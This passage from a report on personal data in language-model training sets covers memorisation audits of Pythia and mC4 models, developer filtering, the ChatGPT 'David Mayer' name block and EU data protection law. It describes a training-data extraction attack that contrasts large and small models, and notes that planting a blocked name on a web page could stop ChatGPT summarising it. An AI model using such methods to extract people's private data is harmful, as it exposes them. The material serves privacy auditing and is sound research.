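This model reproduced 13.6% of the items overall, or about 66 of the 483, and the smallest model reproduced 2.7%, or 13. The rates for the Pile as a whole may differ, because Subramani and colleagues spread their sample across five kinds of source to improve coverage. The phone number figures are based on very few successes, perhaps two of 61 numbers without a country code and four of 81 with one. Other evidence also suggests that phone numbers are hard to memorise. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), two small models of a different design, with 170 million and 629 million parameters, reproduced no phone numbers and few email addresses.

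The estimate of 12.6 million email addresses covers only those the rules can find, so it probably omits an address written as "jane at example dot com". Subramani and colleagues measured the rules' precision but not their recall, which would have required people to read whole documents and mark everything the rules missed. The researchers considered this infeasible without a large team, which would have exposed the private information to many more people. The estimate also presumably counts an address once for each page it appears on, so the number of people affected could be much smaller.

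They left out names altogether, so the audit gives no indication of how many the Pile contains or how many Pythia memorised.

They also measured how close the model's wrong answers were, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for an exact match. With only ten tokens of preceding text, the 6.9-billion-parameter model averaged 0.34. The score alone is weak evidence of the rampant memorisation they infer from it, because a model that guesses an invented address ending in "@gmail.com" gets partial credit for every real Gmail address. More worryingly, the models produced the correct area code about five times as often as the full phone number, and an area code can reveal roughly where someone lives. But a model could also guess an area code from a city mentioned in the preceding text.

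### How much the prompt gives away

Luo and colleagues looked more closely at this kind of guessing. They tested three models trained on mC4, a public multilingual corpus, in 32 languages. Their overlap score for an email address or phone number $s$ and a prompt $p$ is

$$c(s, p) = \frac{\text{length of the longest string that } s \text{ and } p \text{ share}}{\text{length of } s}$$

The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, rarely completed an email address unless this score was high, and that held in every language. Phone numbers followed the same pattern. Given the 100 tokens before each phone number, the model reproduced 118 of roughly 51,000. In many of those 118 cases, the prompt contained a fax number or extension that differed from the answer by only one or two digits.

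In the next test, the models received only a person's name, or a name and one other contact detail, and had to supply the missing email address or phone number. The largest model gave the right email address in 0.06% of attempts. About 80% of these correct answers were Gmail addresses, and the part before the @ was nearly always the person's name, so anyone could guess such addresses without a language model. In languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, the models succeeded only when the name was written in Latin letters.

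The strongest evidence is that the models also correctly completed some addresses that were not in their training data when the prompt contained strong hints. The more an address overlapped with the prompt, the higher the probability the models gave it, and this pattern was much the same whether or not they had trained on the address.

When asked to list some personal email addresses, without being told whose, the largest model produced 140 real ones, about 0.3% of what it wrote. Models often gave general addresses, such as those beginning "info@". The same model also produced 2,074 real phone numbers. Luo and colleagues call this leakage negligible. That seems fair for the email addresses, but 2,074 phone numbers is a lot to dismiss without knowing how many randomly generated numbers would also have been real.

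Deleting an address from the training data prevents a model from memorising it, but not from working it out from the person's name. Deletion could therefore have prevented only the correct answers that remained without hints, and for email addresses in these models there were very few.

We can infer much less about names from this result, because Luo and colleagues used names as hints and never as the target. If someone types "Daniel Reed has" and the model adds "Lyme disease", the prompt and the answer have almost nothing in common, so the leak would pass their test for genuine memorisation, but they did not look for such leaks. They also tested only what the models wrote, not what an attacker with access to the weights might find. Their models may also memorise less of each page than a model like Pythia that trained mostly on English.

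### Passages that a model almost remembers

Chen and Shokri (2026) argue in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* that standard tests miss most of what a model has memorised. In those tests, the model always writes its most probable token, so it fails if even one token is wrong. If the right token was a close second, the model may still have memorised the passage almost perfectly.

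They therefore counted the errors. They took 7,000 passages from the Pile and gave the model everything except the last ten tokens. At each of the ten positions, they checked whether the true token $s_t$ was the model's first choice, supplying the correct text up to that point each time. The number of errors is

$$k = \sum_{t=1}^{10} \mathbf{1}\left[s_t \neq \arg\max_{v} f_\theta(v \mid p, s_1, \ldots, s_{t-1})\right]$$

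where $p$ is the text before the last ten tokens and the bracketed term counts as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The table shows the results for the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters.

| Errors in ten tokens | Share of passages |
|---|---|
| None | 10.5% |
| 1 or 2 | 18.7% |
| 3 or 4 | 28.7% |
| 5 or more | 42.1% |

Chen and Shokri describe the 89.5% of passages in which the model made at least one error as partly memorised. That label is too broad, since the model got at least half of the tokens wrong in 42% of passages. It would also get many tokens right in text it had never seen, because ordinary English and code are often predictable. The label would be more convincing if they had subtracted the model's score on comparable unseen text. The 18.7% of passages with one or two errors are a better guide to what a stronger attack might recover.

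They built such an attack. At each step, it looks at the 20 tokens that the model considers most probable and compares the model with a much smaller one from the same family, which has memorised less. Apart from a constant factor, the score for each token is

$$\frac{P_{\text{large}}}{1 + 3P_{\text{small}}}$$

Suppose the large model gives "the" a probability of 0.5 and "Soames" 0.3, while the small model gives them 0.5 and 0.01. The large model would normally write "the". The attack scores "the" at 0.20 and "Soames" at 0.29, so it chooses "Soames", which only the large model seems to have learned.

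The attack recovered 9.1% of the passages with one error and 0.2% of those with two. It also spoiled about an eighth of the passages the model would otherwise have completed perfectly, by choosing an unusual token where the obvious one was right. An attacker who used only this method would recover slightly fewer passages than with the original method. Using both could raise the total from 10.5% to about 11.3%, but the attacker would have to work out which of two answers was correct.

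The increase is real but small, and most of the near misses still could not be recovered. The attack also needs the model's token probabilities, which a company can withhold. Chen and Shokri used text that was not sensitive, so their results do not show how often a model nearly memorizes a private name. More than 40% of the code passages had no errors, far above the average, so the results depend heavily on the kind of text.

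Other researchers have found that the amount of leakage measured depends on how strict the test is. *PrivacyGuard* (2025) reports that Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model appeared to leak more of the Enron emails when the test counted any completion that overlapped enough with the original, rather than only those that contained it exactly. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) warns that a test which ignores imperfect copies can create "an illusion of no extractable memory".

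### How both findings can hold

Luo and colleagues found that tests count too many successes, while Chen and Shokri found that they count too few. Both can be right, because an exact-match test counts an address that the model guessed from the prompt but misses a passage that the model memorised except for one token.

In a hypothetical audit of 1,000 email addresses, the model gets 20 exactly right. For 16 of these, the prompt contained the person's name, and the model does just as well on similar addresses it never trained on, so it probably guessed them. It probably memorised the other four. The model also comes within one token of another 50 addresses, and a stronger attack recovers five of them. The corrected count is nine instead of 20, and the original test missed five of those nine.

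The two teams also tested different kinds of text. Luo and colleagues tested contact details in 32 languages, while Chen and Shokri tested the last ten tokens of web pages, papers and code. A block of code may appear in hundreds of projects, while an email address may appear on only one web page, so neither team's results can correct the other's numbers.

An auditor testing for leaked names would have to both discount names the model could have guessed and count correct surnames even when the first name is wrong, since a surname may be enough to identify a patient.

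### From presence in a corpus to a leak

A model will not necessarily reveal personal details that appear in its training corpus. When prompted with the exact text that came before each email address, the largest Pythia model tested failed to reproduce about 80% of the addresses. Hong and colleagues make the same point about CommonPool, and they did not try to extract any of the résumés they found. But they cite earlier work in which researchers gave image generators captions from the training data and got back almost identical copies of the original pictures. One of those generators, Stable Diffusion, was trained on part of LAION-5B, an older dataset that overlaps substantially with CommonPool.

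A failed extraction does not prove that a model is safe either, as the Enron experiments showed. The advantage of auditing the corpus is that the results hold for every model trained on it.

Outsiders can't audit the training data of the leading commercial models because the companies don't release it. Hong and colleagues could not establish whether any popular commercial model had been trained on CommonPool. Subramani and colleagues chose Pythia partly because it was one of the few model families with public training data. The main alternative was OLMo, whose developers had already filtered some personal information from its training corpus.

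Outsiders can still ask a closed model about people. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) tested eight models on 50 kinds of personal detail, from date of birth to eye colour. Five of the models were available only through their developers' online interfaces. All eight gave stronger and more accurate associations for famous people than for invented ones, so the method can detect knowledge of people who are widely written about.

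They then tested one of the closed models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 303 ordinary residents of the European Union. It got 11 of the 50 details right at least 60% of the time, including gender, hair colour, languages spoken and sexual orientation. Most of these are easy to guess. A first name usually indicates gender, a surname often suggests a language, and a model that assumes everyone is heterosexual will usually be right. Staufer and Morehouse point out that GPT-4o also correctly predicted blue eyes, which are uncommon worldwide, but blue eyes are common in northern Europe, and a name can suggest that someone comes from there.

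A model's plausible guesses about a person are hard to distinguish from information learned from its training data. An auditor could compare them with the model's answers about people with similar names and backgrounds who do not appear in the training data, but cannot be sure who those people are without access to that data. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial solution for models that have already been trained, using certain identifiers that occur naturally in web text to create the missing comparison set. The Pile contains more than 30,000 types of these identifiers, so an auditor can often test whether a model was trained on particular documents.

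The same approach would be harder to use for names. An auditor can invent a name, but a real person may already have it, and the training data may mention them. A fair comparison would need a list of real people whom the developer had deliberately kept out of the training data, and only the developer could provide it.

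## What developers do about names and what data protection law asks

Outsiders who can't inspect a model's training data have to rely on what its developer reports. The builders of open corpora publish their exact rules for removing personal information, and most of those rules leave names in the text. Companies that keep their data closed usually say they reduce personal information, but they don't say how they do it or how much they miss.

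### What developers say they filter

Dolma, the corpus used to train the OLMo models, is a typical open dataset. Its pattern rules didn't cover names. The developers masked whatever the rules found and dropped any document with more than five matches. FineWeb, a collection of about 15 trillion tokens of web text that Hugging Face released in 2024, replaces email addresses and public IP addresses with dummy ones. Its developers didn't mask phone numbers because pattern rules produced too many false positives, as they did in the audit of the Pile.

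Apertus is a family of open models that two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025. Its developers masked email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers. They also removed pages from websites whose owners had since opted out of AI crawling, which removed every name on those pages but left names that appeared elsewhere. During training they skipped about one token in 50 when computing the loss, so that the model could not learn a long passage in full. This does little to protect names, because a two-token surname has only about a 4% chance of having a token skipped.

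The table compares these with the code corpus for StarCoder, whose developers did look for names, and with three models from large companies.

| Corpus or model | What the developer reports removing | Names covered | Recall published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | Email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses | No | No |
| FineWeb | Email addresses, public IP addresses | No | No |
| Apertus | Email addresses, IP addresses, bank account numbers | No | No |
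| StarCoder | Names, email addresses, passwords and similar items | Yes | Yes, on labelled test files |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | Websites likely to hold a lot of personal information | Not stated | No |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | "Certain personal information" | Not stated | No |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Some personal information, through "advanced data filtering" | Not stated | No |

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 is even vaguer. It mentions data cleaning, deduplication and classification but doesn't connect any of them to personal information.

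These companies may well do more than they publish. OpenAI, for example, has probably used its own name detector on its training data. But a reader of the GPT-5 system card can't tell whether "personal information" includes the name in a clinic note or only phone numbers. *LLMs Are Not Databases* (Stout, 2026), a brief for the International Center for Law and Economics, a US think tank, cites the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 reports as evidence that developers curate their data. The reports do show that some filtering took place, but without a recall figure, nobody can work out how many names were left.

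Google instead reports one result for the finished model, Gemma 3. An automatic detector found no personal information in the passages that the model had reproduced from its training data. Like the VaultGemma test, this covers only long copied passages.

No general law in the US or the EU makes companies publish more than this. Stanford HAI's *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that the public largely depends on developers to protect its privacy voluntarily.

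### Blocking names in the output

A developer who has already trained a model on someone's name can stop the product from writing that name. In late November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that the chatbot stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". They soon found other names that had the same effect, including Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley.

Some of these people had complained about false statements. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery, when in fact he had helped expose it. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and within days ChatGPT could write the name again. Several of the other names stayed blocked longer.

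The company never said which David Mayer, if any, the name in its tool referred to. Many users guessed David Mayer de Rothschild, a British environmentalist. Others pointed to David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester who had trouble with travel and post for years because a wanted militant had used his name as an alias. The chatbot had the same problem as the historian, because a list that contains only a name doesn't distinguish between the people who have it.

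For everyone else called David Mayer, the block was just a fault. A teacher with a David Mayer in the class could not have used ChatGPT to sort the register. Anyone could also have stopped ChatGPT from summarising a web page by putting the name on it, perhaps in tiny print. A block also draws attention to the person it is meant to protect, because users can test names one by one and ask why a particular one fails.

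Deleting a name before training harms namesakes less than blocking it in the model's output. If a developer had removed every "David Mayer" from the corpus, the model could still copy the name from a class register that a user pasted in. But it would have no information about any David Mayer, including the environmentalist and the historian, whose public records would have been removed to protect a third man.

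The ChatGPT block was also shallow, because it filtered out the names without removing them from the models. The same models wrote the names normally for programmers who used OpenAI's interface instead of the chatbot.

When a model's weights are public, its users decide whether to filter out personal data. The Apertus developers therefore ask users to download a filter file, based on people's deletion requests, and to update it every six months. The file contains scrambled versions of the items to block, so that it does not become a public list of people who wanted privacy.

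### When EU law treats a model as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, but not anonymous information. A developer therefore has a lot to gain from showing that a model is anonymous, because the GDPR would then not apply to the model itself, even though it applied to the training data.

National privacy regulators in the EU coordinate through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). In 2024 the Irish regulator, which supervises many large technology companies, asked the Board whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The Board replied in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it does not, and that regulators have to decide case by case.

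A model can never count as anonymous if it is designed to provide personal data, for example by imitating a particular person's voice or answering questions about people in its training data. For other models, the EDPB requires it to be very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain it by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Which methods are likely depends on the cost, the available technology and who has access, so a model on the open internet needs stronger evidence than one that only a company's employees can use.

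The risk must be insignificant "for any data subject", meaning each person in the training data. This is a much harder test than high average recall. Suppose a corpus names 10 million people and a filter removes every mention of 99.9% of them. The remaining 10,000 may include some people with unusual surnames that the filter missed every time. The model would fail the test if an attacker could readily extract the details of even one of them.

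The opinion doesn't tell developers to delete every name, and it sets no minimum recall. Instead, it lists what regulators should look at, and several of the items concern steps taken before training:

- how the developer chose its sources, and whether it left out inappropriate ones;
- whether it considered using anonymous or pseudonymised data, and why not if it didn't;
- how it limited the amount of personal data, including any filter that removed irrelevant personal data before training;
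- whether it used a privacy-preserving training method such as differential privacy.

No single item is decisive. Masking patients' names would count in a hospital group's favour, but the group would still have to show that the remaining details didn't identify anyone. A developer that hadn't filtered its data could in principle pass if its model had memorised none of it.

Blocks on output count for less because, as the EDPB notes, they may make personal data harder to get through queries without affecting what someone with direct access to the model could extract. By that reasoning, the block on "David Mayer" would not have helped make the underlying model anonymous.

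If a developer shows that its model resists one well-known extraction method, a regulator can conclude only that the model resists that method. In the Enron experiments, for example, a different way of sampling revealed far more addresses from the same model.

Developers also need records, ideally of the measures taken for each source of data, including any that an outside supplier of the dataset had already taken. A company that trained on FineWeb could cite the dataset's published rules, which would also show that nobody had looked for names. If a regulator can't confirm from the records that the measures worked, it may find that the company has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance. The phrase "advanced data filtering" would give a regulator little evidence, although a company may give regulators details that it keeps out of its system cards.

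A model that fails the test can still be legal, but its developer needs a legal basis for using personal data. Developers often rely on "legitimate interest", which requires that their aim is lawful and specific, that no less intrusive method would achieve it, and that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh it. Filtering also helps here, because a developer who could easily have removed private people's names will find it harder to argue that keeping them was necessary.

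The test also affects companies that use someone else's model. If the model still contains personal data, the EDPB expects them to check whether the developer obtained that data lawfully. If the developer broke the law during training but then made the model anonymous, the EDPB considers that the earlier breach should not affect the model's later use.

### The proposed rule on leftover sensitive data

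The GDPR is stricter about special categories of data, such as data on health, religion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation, and forbids using them unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The EU's highest court has held that if someone collects a dataset in bulk and can't separate out the sensitive items, a single sensitive item not covered by an exception makes the whole operation unlawful. A scraped corpus of billions of pages will almost certainly contain at least one. No detector finds everything, so on a strict reading a developer could filter carefully and still break the law.

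In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an exception in its Digital Omnibus package. Developers would have to take appropriate measures to avoid collecting sensitive data. If they still found some in a training set or a model, they would have to remove it. If removal took "disproportionate effort", they could leave it in, but would have to protect it from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. CED (2026), from the Council of European Dentists, reproduces the proposed wording. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, sums it up as "avoid–remove–protect".

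A name alone is not usually sensitive in this sense, so the rule would not apply to Daniel Reed's phone book entry, but it would apply to a note that says he has Lyme disease. Deleting his name from the note would be enough only if the rest of it could not identify him, since otherwise it would still be health data about him.

The duty to remove applies only to data that the developer "identifies", so it would not cover a name that the filter missed and nobody later noticed. That could reward developers for not looking very hard, unless regulators insist on a good filter at the first step. The duty also has an exception for "disproportionate effort". Deleting a line from a text file is easy, but removing it from a finished model may mean training the model again, which a developer would surely call disproportionate. In many cases, the developer would then use an output filter instead, like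 the one on "David Mayer".

An output filter could not keep the data from third parties if the model's weights are public. Taken literally, the rule might therefore require the developer to retrain or withhold such a model, at least if someone could extract the data from it.

In a joint statement, the European regulators EDPB and EDPS (2026), the second of which supervises the EU's own institutions, welcomed the aim of an exception for incidental and leftover data. They accept that developers can't always avoid collecting some, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objects that the change would weaken protection by letting sensitive data stay in AI systems whenever removal was judged disproportionate. Both points are fair, because without an exception the law requires more than any filter can deliver, while a loose exception would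 excuse developers who had barely tried to remove the data.

As of December 2026, the proposal is not law. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions can start only after that, and any part of the proposal could still change.

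The Council of the EU has kept the exception but tightened it. Its April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), limits the exception to cases where a developer did not intend to use sensitive data but some was included with the rest. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes the October version as requiring deletion unless it is technically impossible. If the final wording matches that description, cost alone would no longer justify keeping the data.

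The same package also changed the AI Act. Those changes have been in force since July 2026 and mainly postponed deadlines for high-risk AI systems. They did not alter the GDPR's rules on sensitive data, so developers can't yet rely on the new exception.

The Council's text also contains a broader provision that would matter more for ordinary names. It would let companies use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without asking for consent. Cornelißen thinks this would put into law what many companies already do, with the balancing test still in place. The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the provision presumes the company's interest always wins, and calls it "digital expropriation". If noyb is right, developers would have less legal reason to remove names that are not tied to anything sensitive.

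### Whether a model stores personal data

All of this assumes that a trained model can contain personal data, which some lawyers and regulators deny. The data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark hold that language models don't contain personal data. If so, Moerel and Storm report in *Using special categories of data for training LLMs*, people's rights over their data can't apply to the model itself.

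Stout makes the fullest recent case for this side. A database has a row for each person that someone can look up or delete, while a model has only numbers that make some sequences of words more probable than others. The model usually generates new sentences, and the output "John Doe is a lawyer in Chicago" may just combine a common name, a common job and a big city. Stout therefore argues that the law should focus on what a model discloses, and notes that most US privacy law already works this way. The federal health privacy law, for instance, applies to hospitals, insurers and their contractors, so it normally wouldn't cover a general AI company that trained on a leaked clinic note.

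The EDPB agrees with much of that description, including that models usually hold probabilities rather than separate records, but it differs on whether this matters. In its view, information can relate to a person even when it is encoded in a form nobody can read directly, and a model's weights may be such an encoding if someone can extract the original information. The EDPB also counts inaccurate statements that a model infers about a real person as personal data, whereas Stout wants to keep invented claims legally separate from leaks.

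The storage metaphor probably can't settle the argument. An encrypted file has no readable rows either, and few people would say it stores nothing. But a model that can guess an email address from someone's name and employer doesn't need to have stored it, as the tests on mC4 showed. The difference between storing and guessing is whether the model could have produced the information without training on it.

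Stout also relies on evidence that memorisation is rare, but the brief overstates what this evidence shows. Stout cites tests in which recent models continued 1% to 4% of training passages word for word, but acknowledges that the tests used ordinary text and don't directly measure leaks of personal information. Pythia's rate for email addresses was several times higher.

The brief also cites a 2021 study in which GPT-2 generated more than 600,000 texts and researchers confirmed 604 copies from its training data, "about a 0.1% rate". The researchers checked only the 1,800 most suspicious-looking texts, and a third of those were copies. Nobody knows how many of the rest were. Carlini, who led the study, says that to deny that models memorise is "to deny science". He explains that his team had little to gain from looking for more copies, because the study was meant to show that a model could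 violate privacy at all.

Stout has better support for saying that the risk falls mainly on people who appear often online, which fits the Hubble results on repetition. But the average risk can be low while some people's risk is high, and the EDPB's test concerns those people.

US law is also not uniform. Stout writes that California's privacy law doesn't expressly treat model weights as personal information. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* described a proposal to extend that law to personal information in AI systems, and California adopted it in 2024. Under the amended law, personal information can exist in AI systems that can output it. This is closer to the European view, but the law doesn't specify how to prove what a given model can output.

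Suppose a filter missed Daniel Reed's name in a clinic note and a model memorised his illness. The table shows roughly what each view implies.

| Situation | If only disclosure counts | If extractable information counts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has extracted his details yet | The model breaks no privacy rule | The model contains his health data if extraction is reasonably likely |
| The developer blocks his name in its chatbot | This may be enough | It lowers the risk from queries, but his data is still in the model |
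| The developer releases the weights | A problem arises when someone gets his details out | The release itself may pass on his data |
| He asks for his details to be removed | The developer can answer with a block | His request covers the model as well as the training set |

The GDPR applies to the training set under both views of the weights, because the set contains his name in plain text. Both views also lead to the same conclusion if the filter missed the name but the model never memorised it, since the model then has nothing about him to disclose or extract. The developer should still delete the note before training the next model.
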